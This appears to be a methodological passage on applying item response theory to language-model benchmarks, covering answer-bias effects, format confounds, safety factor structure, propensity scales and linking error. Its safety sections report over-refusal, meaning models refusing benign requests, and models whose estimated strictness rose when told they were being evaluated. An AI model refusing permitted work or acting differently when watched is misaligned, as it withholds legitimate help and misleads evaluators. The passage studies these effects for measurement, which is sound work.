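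Ackerman proposed setting the boundary with a "validity sector", the range of item directions that the test's makers accept as valid mixtures of traits. On most standardised tests, the items fit within a sector of 30 to 45 degrees. In the earlier example with discriminations of (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), the old and new items are 67 degrees apart, so no sector of the usual width contains both.

### Items that group by their correct answer

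Luo and colleagues used the latent space item response model, which adds a map to the Rasch model:

log-odds of passing = θ_m + β_i − ‖z_m − w_i‖

θ_m is the overall performance of language model m, and β_i is the easiness of item i. The last term is the distance between the language model's position z_m and the item's position w_i on a two-dimensional map. The shorter the distance, the higher the chance of passing, so items close together favour the same language models. The software finds the positions from passes and failures alone, without any information about what the items contain.

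They fitted it to the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and then looked up the items' correct answers. The 250 items of a navigation task formed two separate groups, the 145 whose correct answer was "No" and the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes".

The researchers measured this grouping by calculating the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task that had the same correct answer as the item. They rescaled the average share so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect grouping. The result was 0.96 for items with the answers "Yes" and "No", 0.89 for "True" and "False", 0.70 for "Valid" and "Invalid", and 0.37 for lettered options.

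In a logic task called Web of Lies, the model BgGPT passed all 122 items with the answer "Yes" and none of the 128 with the answer "No". Hebrew-Gemma passed all the "No" items and none of the "Yes" items. Their pass rates of 49% and 51% are what a model would get by always giving the same answer, although the stored records do not include the models' answers. A much stronger model, calme, passed over 90% of both kinds, so the task also measures something besides a preference for one answer.

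Such a preference can make new probes seem to measure a new dimension. Suppose two equally able models would have log-odds of 1 of passing any item if they had no preference between answers. One model's preference raises its log-odds by 1 when the correct answer is "No" and lowers them by 1 when it is "Yes", and the other model's does the reverse. Both pass 69% of an old battery with equal numbers of each answer. If the correct answer to 80% of the new probes is "No", the first model passes 80% of them and the second passes 58%.

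### Three ways to score the same questions

Luo and colleagues tested whether the grouping depends on the format by running 18 open-weight models on 2,399 items from BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR under three protocols. In each protocol, the model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability.

| Protocol | Shown in the prompt | Probabilities compared |
|---|---|---|
| Text scoring without labels | Option texts | Option texts |
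| Text scoring with labels | Labels and option texts | Option texts |
| Label scoring | Labels and option texts | Labels, such as (A) |

With the prompt unchanged, switching from text scoring to label scoring increased the grouping by 0.063 for 17 of the 18 models (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095). Showing the labels while still scoring the texts changed it by −0.019, with an interval that just includes zero. The scoring rule therefore seems to matter more than the appearance of the question, but option texts are longer than labels, and length also affects these probabilities. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the maps. Including the eighteenth model, which is very small, raised the estimate from 0.063 to 0.091.

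The researchers also reassigned the labels while keeping the options in the same order. The models chose the same option again in 57% of cases and the same label in only 19%, so a preference for particular labels does not explain most choices. Since each option also kept its position, the models could have been responding to either its wording or its position.

### Rankings without the answer effects

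Luo and colleagues then added a term for how much better or worse each language model does on items with a particular correct answer. With one such term for each of the 41 answers in BIG-Bench Hard, the grouping of "Yes" and "No" items fell from 0.96 to 0.37. With separate terms for each task, it fell to 0.11.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B passed 3,239 items and a variant of Phi-3-mini passed 3,253, but on 2,158 items only one of them was correct. DeepSeek ranked 344th and Phi 396th when the score included the answer effects. When the researchers left those effects out and kept all other estimates the same, DeepSeek rose to 97th and Phi fell to 814th, while the median model moved 61 places.

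The size of these moves depends on where the analyst sets zero for the answer effects, because adding a constant to all of a model's effects and subtracting it from θ changes no probability. Luo and colleagues made each model's 41 effects average zero, weighting every answer equally. Seventeen of the answers are numbers that occur only in a counting task, so 4% of the items received 41% of the weight. DeepSeek passed 61% of the counting items and Phi 39%, so counting skill probably accounts for part of the gap. If the researchers had weighted the effects by the number of items, every model's average effect across items would have been zero, and leaving that average out would have changed no rank. With separate effects for each task, Phi ranked 615th and DeepSeek 229th.

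Adjusting scores statistically for a format effect can also give different results from testing without the format. For the 17 models, rankings from label scoring correlated at 0.98 with rankings from text scoring without labels. The correlation fell to 0.88 after the researchers fitted label effects and left them out of the score. A team that distrusts a format should rerun the items in another format instead of relying on such an adjustment.

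Answer effects did not account for everything on the map. In a cohort of 100 models, adding the map to a fit that already had effects for every combination of task and answer reduced prediction error (log loss) on hidden results from 0.354 to 0.332. The remaining differences between models could come from a trait or from another feature of the format.

### Crossing content with format

If all the old items are multiple-choice and all the new probes are free text graded by a judge, the team cannot separate the effect of content from the effect of format. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a solution in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which testers measure every trait by every method. Here the team would also write free-text versions of the old kind of item and multiple-choice versions of the new kind.

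In the table, a general factor accounts for 0.5 of the variance in each set of scores. Content accounts for another 0.3 in the first column, and format accounts for another 0.3 in the second. In the third column, content accounts for 0.3 and format for 0.2.

| Sets of items compared | New trait only | Format effect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different format | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
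| Different content, same format | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Different content, different format | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the rewritten items, the team sees only the last row, where the correlation is 0.5 whatever the cause.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to existing benchmarks, using results from 53 models. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated how much more alike two benchmarks' model rankings are when the benchmarks share a concept or a format. The coefficient was 0.138 for a shared concept and 0.275 for a shared format. When they grouped formats only by whether a judge scored the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

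Desai and colleagues acknowledge, however, that existing benchmarks are not a crossed design. Refusal tests often use a judge and reasoning tests often do not, so tests that share a format may produce similar rankings partly because they all measure capability. The multiple-choice refusal test SGBench-mcq is more informative, because its rankings grouped with those of other multiple-choice tests and not with those of judge-scored refusal tests. But picking the safe option from a list may not draw on the same disposition as declining a request.

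Crossing also works for language. *DEPART* (2026) splits the variation in multilingual scores into parts for the model, the language, the benchmark and their combinations. On reasoning tests, combinations of model and benchmark accounted for the largest part (46%), so many of the differences between models depended on the benchmark rather than the language.

### Rewriting, prediction and replication

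A team that cannot run a full crossed design can rewrite only the new probes in a second format. If the models that stood out on the original probes also stand out on the rewritten ones, after correction for unreliability, the factor does not depend on the first format. If the factor disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the rewriting may have removed the behaviour itself. For example, a multiple-choice question about what a model would do under pressure does not put the model under pressure. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a dissociation between language models' self-reported traits in questionnaires and their behaviour.

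If the trait is real, adding it to θ should also improve predictions of behaviour outside the battery. The outside measure must use a different format, since a judge's leniency would also predict scores on another benchmark with the same judge. Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the outside measure may be unreliable or may not involve the trait.

Comparing a benchmark with outside tests sometimes suggests a different name for what it measures. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Many BBQ questions do not give enough information to choose between two people, so a model can fail through prejudice or poor reasoning. BBQ is also multiple-choice, which may account for some of its correlation with reasoning tests.

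If a factor replicates in a new cohort, it is less likely to have come from chance or from one model family, especially if the new cohort has different families. A format effect can replicate just as reliably, so replication is not evidence against one. Desai and colleagues reached similar conclusions, including that format had an influence, from 27 models released before October 2024 and from 26 released after it.

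A real trait can also fail to reappear. Ackerman and Ma give the example of mathematics problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. Among fourth graders, some of whom read poorly, the results reflect both reading and mathematics. Among fifth graders who all read well enough, results on the same problems reflect mostly mathematics. A factor for following instructions could likewise disappear as language models improve, and return if the team tests weaker models.

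Paquin and Jain object to factors that analysts name only after seeing them, because such a factor comes out of the analysis and was never a hypothesis that the data could have rejected. Before testing a new cohort, the team should therefore write down which items belong to the factor and which models it expects to score high on it.

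## Refusal, truthfulness and other dispositions

A model can't have too much of an ability, but a disposition, such as strictness in refusing requests, can be too weak or too strong. Researchers often call dispositions "propensities". In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) complain that evaluators use "capability", "propensity" and "value" interchangeably and confuse all of them with observed performance. The distinction matters for a growing battery because a disposition may not follow the response curves used for abilities.

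### Monotone and unfolding responses

In a monotone model, the chance of passing always rises with the trait. The 2PL is monotone as long as every discrimination is positive. In an unfolding model, the chance of passing peaks at some trait level and falls on either side. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) gives a simple version, exp(−(kθ + d)²/2), which peaks at θ = −d/k.

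Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply the idea to language models. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless model fails by choosing the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one fails by choosing the $10. Their curve multiplies a rising logistic function by a falling one:

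P(θ) = A / [(1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))]

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the successful range, and A scales the peak to 1. The gamble has limits of −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a = 1.65, the chance of success is 1 at θ = −1, about 0.54 at either limit and 0.04 at θ = 3. If u is infinite, the second factor disappears and the formula becomes the 2PL.

The 2PL parameters fitted to such an item depend on the cohort. Models at θ = −4 and −2 pass the gamble 17% and 90% of the time, which gives a = 1.86. Models at θ = 0 and 2 pass it 90% and 17% of the time, which gives a = −1.86. In a cohort spread evenly around the peak, a is close to zero and the item looks useless.

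Scoring is also harder, because a failure doesn't show whether the model has too little of the trait or too much. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) warns that the distribution of a respondent's possible trait levels can have several peaks. The battery therefore needs items whose passing ranges end at different trait levels.

### Scoring direction in refusal

A stricter model is more likely to refuse both harmful requests, which is a pass, and benign ones, which is a failure. The probability of passing therefore rises with strictness on harmful items and falls with it on benign items. Since each item is monotone, modeling refusal does not require an unfolding curve for each one.

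Suppose half the battery consists of harmful requests that a model at θ = −1 refuses half the time, and the other half consists of benign requests that a model at θ = 1 refuses half the time. All the slopes have an absolute value of 1.

| Strictness θ | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests answered | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 95% | 61% |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |

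The pass rate is highest for the model in the middle and the same for the very lax and very strict models. If the team counts every refusal as 1, the three models score 16%, 50% and 84%. The score then tracks a single trait, which is strictness rather than safety.

The results depend on whether the software allows negative discriminations. Spagliardi and colleagues allow only positive ones, as do many 2PL fits. In a joint fit with that restriction, benign requests scored as passes would get discriminations near zero and look like bad items. An unfolding model would not fix this, since *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* reports that reverse-scored items get flat curves there too.

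A mismatch in scoring direction can also create false differences between groups. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) re-examines a comparison of language models with human survey respondents. The survey included 13 reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a negative attitude. The answers to these items were already reversed in the human file but not in the model file. Before reversal, people averaged 1.86 on these items, close to gpt-5.4-mini's 1.97, but after reversal they averaged 4.14. The mismatch roughly doubled the apparent divergence on these items.

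### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 134 models' trait estimates from their eight separate benchmark fits. One factor explained 47% of the variance and two explained 69%. They preferred three factors, which explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
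| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Similarity score and classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Text matching |

SORRY-Bench and AHB, like HarmBench, test whether models refuse harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer benign requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more benign ones. The trade-off is only partial, because even a correlation of −0.77 leaves about 40% of the variance in one score unexplained by the other. Some of that is measurement error, but some models may be better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

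The evidence against a single safety trait is strong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four traits directly to the items and tested these models on held-out language models. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, adding a third by 6,794 and adding a fourth by 2,286.

The third factor is less certain. One variant of parallel analysis kept only two factors, and the Bayesian information criterion was also best with two traits. The researchers say they "cannot cleanly adjudicate" between two and three.

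Two of the factors also rest on only two benchmarks each. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58, and TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer at 0.52. Many things besides a common disposition could produce one moderate correlation. The factor names also fit loosely. AdvBench consists of plain harmful instructions, so it is odd that it falls under contextual harm and not with HarmBench, and Do-Not-Answer is a refusal benchmark but is paired with TruthfulQA. In their post about the work, the researchers say they "eyeballed" the names, which need more validation.

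Differences in scoring method could also explain why the two factors separate. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use language models as judges, while AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two that use text matching. The contextual-harm factor could therefore partly reflect how text matching misreads certain styles of answer. A team could test this by regrading the stored AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge. If AdvBench then loaded on the refusal factor, the scoring method would be the likely cause of the separation.

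The same post warns that future models will need their own calibration and validation. This applies to the factors as well as the item parameters. If developers learn to train models that refuse harmful requests but still answer benign ones, the negative correlation will weaken, and harm refusal and over-refusal may become separate dimensions.

### A safety battery that grows in three steps

A team might start with harm-refusal probes like those in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, find that a single trait describes the results well, and call that trait "safety". The team cannot use the score to tell a careful model from one that refuses everything.

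The team then adds over-refusal probes, which a model passes by answering. The average of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlates at about −0.74 with OR-Bench-Hard, calculated from the reported correlations. If the team standardises the two kinds of score and averages them with equal weight, the result has 87% less variance than either kind alone, so most models end up with similar scores. The average also correlates at only 0.36 with either kind.

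Reversing the over-refusal score makes the scale coherent again. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this in a composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the correlation between model ranks estimated from 25 adaptively chosen items and the full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But the reversed composite measures strictness, so a model can raise its "safety" score by refusing more benign requests. A one-trait fit that allows negative discriminations has the same effect without deliberate reversal. In the researchers' fit, HarmBench had a weight of 0.92 on the single trait and OR-Bench-Hard had −0.64.

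Finally, the team adds truthfulness probes. The refusal and truthfulness factors correlated at 0.01, so changing the direction in which probes are scored can't put them on one scale. If the traits are exactly uncorrelated and all the probes discriminate equally well, a one-trait fit recovers whichever trait has more probes. With 100 refusal probes and 99 truthfulness probes, the fitted "safety" trait is refusal. Adding two truthfulness probes changes it to truthfulness, even though the models are the same.

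Averaging the traits would give each a fixed weight, so a model could make up for false statements by refusing more requests. The team can avoid this by separately reporting how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it answers benign ones, and how truthful it is. If the team needs one number for a decision, it has to choose weights based on the harm it expects from each kind of failure, because the weights can't be derived from the models' answers.

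### Adaptive safety tests

Within one benchmark, a single trait can still be useful. Spagliardi and colleagues tested adaptive selection on their six safety benchmarks by repeatedly holding out ten models, calibrating on the rest and comparing the short test's ranking with the full benchmark's. On every benchmark where the rank correlation could exceed 0.90, adaptive testing reached that level with at least 80% fewer items. On AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk, it needed about six of the 5,694 items, a reduction of 99.9%.

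Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar advantage for adaptive item selection in very short tests. Score estimates for HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had 18% to 34% less error with ten adaptively chosen items than with ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks.

These results show that a short test can reproduce a benchmark's own ranking, but not that the benchmark measures safety. Hofmann and colleagues checked capability tests against a second benchmark, but Spagliardi and colleagues consider this "ill-posed" for safety tests because safety benchmarks target different harms rather than one underlying competence.

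An adaptive test would rarely select probes of a new disposition, because they discriminate poorly on the existing scale. The team could add hundreds of them with hardly any effect on the scores. Each new disposition therefore needs its own adaptive test or a fixed quota of items.

### Propensity scales built from rubrics

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a rubric to place items on a scale, instead of calibrating them on a cohort. The rubric has seven levels, from −3 to 3, and GPT-4.1 reads each item and estimates the range of levels at which a model would succeed. They then estimate a language model's θ from its passes and failures. A new item needs no anchors, because its rating already places it on the scale. A different rater might place the same item elsewhere, so the question becomes whether item parameters are invariant across raters rather than across cohorts.

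The study tested four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, which is giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. System prompts pushed 12 language models towards each of seven levels of these propensities. The intended and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and propensity, although the correlation for one model's introversion was only 0.12. The scale therefore registers deliberate changes. This is weaker evidence that it measures a model's default tendencies, because a model told to be reckless may simply be following instructions.

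Anyone testing default tendencies should check whether they help predict other results. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding propensity ratings to ratings of the abilities each item requires improved predictions only slightly. For a benchmark left out of training, the chance that the predictions ranked a random success above a random failure rose by 0.019. Within the benchmarks used for training, it rose by 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

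*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a related team, extended the method to 28 propensities and 8,376 items. GPT-4o wrote each item for a specified range, and GPT-5.1 rated the finished item without seeing that range. Both ends of the range matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level for 83.2%, though one level is a large error on a seven-level scale. The researchers caution that agreement shows only internal consistency, because both steps used the same rubrics.

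Every specified range in this battery extends to one end of the scale, such as "at least −2" or "at most 1". The items are therefore essentially monotone in opposite directions, like harmful and benign requests. Both kinds are needed to locate a middle level.

Because prompts easily shift dispositions, an estimate holds only for the conditions of the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When models followed this instruction on every HarmBench item, their estimated trait rose by a median of 1.69. A check for improbable answer patterns flagged only 35% of these runs, since a uniformly cautious model answers like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the new estimate with the model's earlier θ caught 84%.

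### Human questionnaires given to language models

Personality questionnaires offer ready-made scales for dispositions, but their parameters were estimated from people's answers. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compares the structure of answers to two questionnaires between people and three language models. It concludes that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar traits in both, and that the traits may not exist in language models.

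In an example from Sühr and colleagues, the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness, a measure of how strongly the answer reflects the trait, of 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. The trait therefore accounts for 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. But runs of a single model differ only through random sampling and the earlier answers in the conversation, so variation between runs is a poor substitute for differences between individuals.

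*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing 56 language models with 20,993 people. Its test uses reverse-keyed items. Someone who agrees with "I worry a lot" should disagree with "I am usually calm", while a respondent who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. If the trait has variance T and this response bias has variance B, the correlation between average answers to the two kinds of item, before reversal and ignoring random error, is

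r = (B − T) / (B + T)

The bias therefore accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the combined variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes values of r from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in language models. Bias thus accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance in people and 81% to 90% in language models. Most of the apparent personality differences between language models on these questionnaires are therefore differences in how readily they agree.

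Giving a language model detailed information about a person does not make its answers fully comparable with people's. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) prompted models to answer as particular people, using those people's earlier survey answers. With Gemma-4-31B-it, the items formed the five expected personality groups under every input condition. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, they did so under only one, so even the grouping of items can depend on the language model. No comparison with people reached metric invariance, which requires equal loadings, and more than half the items differed significantly.

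### The case for tests built for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop using human tests and develop tests for AI. They compare a language model's personality score to a pulse reading from a robot arm, where the device returns a number even though there is no pulse. Similar averages are weak evidence of a shared trait, because giving the same answer to every question also produces a score near the middle once the reverse-keyed items are reversed. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may mean nothing for a language model, and traits that distinguish language models may have no human counterpart.

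Human surveys also fail to meet the requirement of invariance. *GYROval* points out that the index of values it draws on is not invariant across countries. This is a weak argument that the requirement is too strict here, because imperfect comparisons between countries do not justify a comparison in which response bias outweighs the trait.

A test written for AI can have the same faults as one borrowed from human psychology. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' self-reports did not match their behaviour, even on a questionnaire designed for them. Borrowed human vocabulary is therefore only part of the problem, and asking a model to describe itself may be the larger part. The safety benchmarks were also built for AI, but their scores mix strictness with safety and may depend on which judge grades the responses.

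Romero and colleagues keep human concepts such as risk aversion, so that readers can relate the results to research on people, but write new items that require the model to choose an action. They acknowledge that the human concepts may lead to misleading explanations of a model's behaviour. Their approach is a reasonable source of candidate traits, but before adding one to a battery, a team still needs evidence from language models that the new items measure a common trait and that the trait predicts behaviour in other settings.

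## Deciding whether an old estimate still stands

Suppose a team publishes a trait estimate of 1.2 for a language model, based on 60 items, and then adds 20 new probes. People may use the old estimate to make three claims.

- **A summary of the old items.** Given the old items' parameters, 1.2 is the trait level that best accounts for the model's answers to them. Adding probes can't alter this, because it changes neither the answers nor the old items.
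- **A forecast of the new probes.** The model will pass the new probes about as often as a model at θ = 1.2 should. Its answers to those probes can prove this wrong.
- **A value on the joint scale.** The model's level is still 1.2 on a scale that covers all 80 items. This depends on the link between old and new items and on how much weight the new probes get.

Most readers of a safety score want a forecast of how the model will behave. Showing that nothing about the old test has changed supports the old score only as a summary of how the model did on that test.

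### Premises and refutations

The forecast and the joint value hold if five premises are true.

| Premise | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The old items have kept their parameters | Some old items lie well off the line that relates their earlier difficulties to their current ones |
| The model and the test conditions are the same | The model's results on the old items differ from its stored results by more than repeated runs normally do |
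| The new probes measure the same trait or composite | Among models with the same θ, results on the new probes still correlate with one another |
| The new probes have the same parameters for every model family | One family's models consistently do better or worse on the new probes than their old θ predicts |
| The link is precise enough | The uncertainty in the link is as large as the differences the team wants to report |

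To find out which premise failed when old and new results differ, the team has to work out what else each explanation predicts. The OECD did this for PISA, its survey of 15-year-old pupils. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average reading scores fell by about 14 points between 2022 and 2025. One possible explanation was that pupils now tire more quickly during the test, in which case scores should have fallen most among pupils who took reading second. But the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports that the decline from 2018 to 2025 was more often steeper among pupils who took reading first.

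### Comparing old and new estimates

Suppose a model's estimate is 1.2 on the old items (standard error 0.25) and 1.9 on the new probes (standard error 0.30). The difference of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.39, so it is 1.8 standard errors from zero. Even if every premise held, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 7% of models, or about six in a cohort of 80.

An average gap of 0.7 across a family of eight models is much stronger evidence. If the models' errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.39/√8 = 0.14, so the gap is 5 standard errors. If the errors correlate at 0.3 because the models are related, the standard error is 0.24 and the gap is still 2.9 standard errors.

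These comparisons can reveal only differences between models. When a team calibrates the new probes on the same cohort, the calibration sets their difficulties so that the average gap is close to zero. A model family with an unusual result also shifts the difficulties towards values that fit that result, so the team should leave that family out of the calibration before measuring its gap.

Under the Rasch model, the team can use the Martin-Löf test, a likelihood-ratio test that uses data from all the AI models at once to check whether the old and new items measure one trait or a separate trait for each set. *An Unconditional Likelihood Ratio for Testing Item Homogeneity in the Rasch Model* describes a similar test, whose null hypothesis is that trait levels are the same on every set of items apart from an added constant.

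The Martin-Löf test needs far more models than most cohorts have. It uses a table that counts the models with each combination of old and new scores. For 60 old and 20 new items, the table has 61 × 21 = 1,281 cells. Verguts and De Boeck's *A note on the Martin-Löf test for unidimensionality* follows a rule that each cell should have an expected count of at least five, which would require at least 6,405 models. The paper also reports a simulation of 500 one-trait data sets, each with 24 items in two equal halves and 5,000 test takers. The test should have given a false alarm in about 5% of the data sets, but it gave none. The paper suggests simulating the cut-off instead.

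The test can also miss real differences between traits. Verhelst (2002), in *Testing the unidimensionality assumption of the Rasch model*, simulated 1,000 test takers and two sets of eight items. When the traits correlated at 0.85, which Verhelst notes is about the correlation between reading and mathematics in PISA, the test detected the second trait in 63% of the data sets. He proposes a more powerful test whose chi-square cut-off is accurate in smaller samples.

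### Linking error

Linking error is the uncertainty about where results from one calibration belong on the scale of another. It affects every test taker in the same way, so testing more of them does not average it out. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) adds it to the standard error of a change between two surveys:

SE(change) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link²)

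SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages. To estimate the linking error for 2018, the OECD put earlier results on the 2018 scale and compared the new country averages with the published ones. The spread of the differences gives the linking error. Between 2015 and 2018, it was 3.93 points for reading, 2.33 for mathematics and 1.51 for science.

Suppose a country's average rose by 9 points in that period, and both averages have a standard error of 3. Without linking error, the rise has a standard error of 4.2 and is statistically significant at 2.1 standard errors. Including the linking error for reading increases the standard error to 5.8, so the rise is only 1.6 standard errors and no longer significant. Even a country that tested every pupil would need a change of about 7.7 points in reading to rule out linking error as the cause.

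Linking error cancels out in comparisons within one survey, such as the gap between girls and boys. For the same reason, a poor link between two versions of an AI battery has little effect on how this year's models rank against one another, but it can distort measured progress since last year.

PISA's linking error covers only error in the scale's position and is the same at every score. A battery for models that keep improving also needs to allow for error in the size of the scale's unit. If the linking constant A is 5% too large, a model three units above the scale's zero point gets an estimate 0.15 too high.

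### The index of population invariance

A link can be precise for the cohort as a whole and still be wrong for one model family. The index by Dorans and Holland, which compares each group's conversion with the overall one, can reveal this. At a given score, it is

RMSD(y) = √(Σ w_c [e_c(y) − e(y)]²) / σ

Here y is a score on the new battery, and e_c(y) is the old-battery score that it converts to when the analyst uses only family c. The conversion for all models together is e(y), the family's share of the models is w_c, and σ is the standard deviation of the old scores. von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, use a linear conversion:

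e(y) = μ_old + (σ_old/σ_new)(y − μ_new)

Suppose two families of equal size both average 60% on the old battery, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 50% on the new one. On the new battery, the standard deviation is 10 points in family A and 12.5 in family B, or 11.3 when the two are pooled.

| New score | Converted using A | Converted using B | Converted using both | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
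| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 80% | 76% | 77.7% | 0.20 |

The difference between the families is zero at the average score but four points among strong models, which usually matter most. Averaging the squared differences over all scores and then taking the square root gives a single value for the battery, here 0.11.

Testers often compare the index with half a reporting unit, since rounding hides smaller differences. If the team reports whole percentage points, the limit here is 0.5/10 = 0.05, and the link fails. But *Measuring Subpopulation Invariance in Test Equating with Equivalence Testing* points out that some dependence on the group is normal in practice, so a team might base a wider limit on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

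The index is also noisy. Von Davier and colleagues computed it for men and women on a 40-item licensing exam with about 5,400 test takers per form. It never exceeded 0.05, below the limit of 0.07, but the upper end of its 95% interval was above the limit at most scores. With 500 test takers, the single-value version had a standard error of about 0.10. Different people took the two forms of that exam, whereas the same language models can take both batteries, which removes some of the noise. But the index can't be negative, so chance differences between small families always push it up.

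### A worked audit

In this invented example, a team has a battery of 60 harmful requests, each sent as a single message. It adds 20 probes in which the user keeps insisting after a refusal. Eighty models, six or seven from each of 12 families, answer both sets. The trait is strictness in refusing, which has a standard deviation of 1 across the models. A typical standard error is 0.25 on the old items and 0.40 on the new probes. Before looking at the results, the team decides that a gap of 0.25 would matter.

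The team first confirms that the old items have kept their difficulties, then calibrates the new probes with the old parameters fixed. Weber and colleagues found that samples below 100 were too small to recover item parameters adequately, so the team gives every probe a discrimination of 1.25 and estimates only the difficulties. Recalibrating on resampled families gives a linking error of 0.08, which is small for a single model but would matter for the average of many models.

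All three checks on the whole cohort look good.

| Check | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between new and old estimates | 0.00 | Uninformative, because the calibration forces it towards zero |
| Correlation between old and new estimates | 0.87, or 0.98 after correction for unreliability | Not significantly below 1 |
| Population invariance index for 40 open-weight and 40 closed models | 0.07 | Below the limit of 0.25 |

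The team then measures each family's average gap, leaving that family out of the calibration. Eleven families have average gaps between −0.41 and 0.38. The seven models in the open-weight family K have an average gap of −0.80, so when the user insists, they are less strict than their old estimates predict. In simulations where related models share errors, a family's average gap has a standard error of 0.27. K's gap is 3.0 standard errors from zero, just above the cut-off of 2.9 for 12 comparisons.

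The checks on the whole cohort did not detect this because K includes only seven of the 80 models, so its gap hardly lowers the correlation. Averaged over all 40 open-weight models, the gap is only −0.14, which puts each group 0.07 from the overall conversion.

K only just exceeded the cut-off, so the team writes 20 more probes with different requests and wording. K's gap on these is −0.70, or 2.6 standard errors. The cut-off is now 1.96 because the team is testing a single family, named in advance. The two results share the same old estimates, so they are not fully independent, but together they are good evidence. A second judge grades K's responses almost identically, so a scoring problem is unlikely.

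Of the three claims about a K model with an old estimate of 1.2, the summary still holds but the forecast fails. If the first 20 probes have difficulties near 1, a model at 1.2 should pass about 11 of them, but a model at 0.4 passes about six. On the joint scale, weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives 0.98, which would put this model behind one from another family that scores 1.1 on both sets. That 0.98 describes neither how strictly the model handles single requests nor how well it holds out under pressure.

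The audit found no evidence against the forecast for the other 11 families, but it did not confirm the forecast either. Their 95% intervals extend about 0.5 on each side of the estimated gap, so none of them excludes a gap of 0.25.

### Responses to a failed check

| Response | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the items that fail | One score on the old scale | The battery covers less, possibly missing the behaviour that prompted the addition |
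| Report two scores | The meaning of the old score and the new finding | No single ranking, and a less precise score for the new probes |
| Fit a general trait with specific ones | One main score, with departures from it shown separately | Many more parameters to estimate from the same few families |
| Keep the old battery for trends | Comparisons with earlier models | Extra runs, and items that become too easy or leak |
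| Start a new scale | Freedom to redesign the battery | Comparisons with models that nobody can run again |

Of the possible responses, dropping items is the easiest to misuse. If the team removed the probes on which K does worst, the gap would shrink and the battery would pass the audit, but readers would no longer learn that K gives in under pressure. Removing half of the 20 probes would also raise the probes' standard error from 0.40 to about 0.57. The team should drop a probe only if it finds a fault in the wording or grading that would be a fault regardless of which family did badly.

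Reporting two scores keeps the finding visible. PISA's 2025 survey added computational problem solving and scored it separately from science and mathematics. Scores can be reported separately even when they are highly correlated, as PISA does with reading and mathematics.

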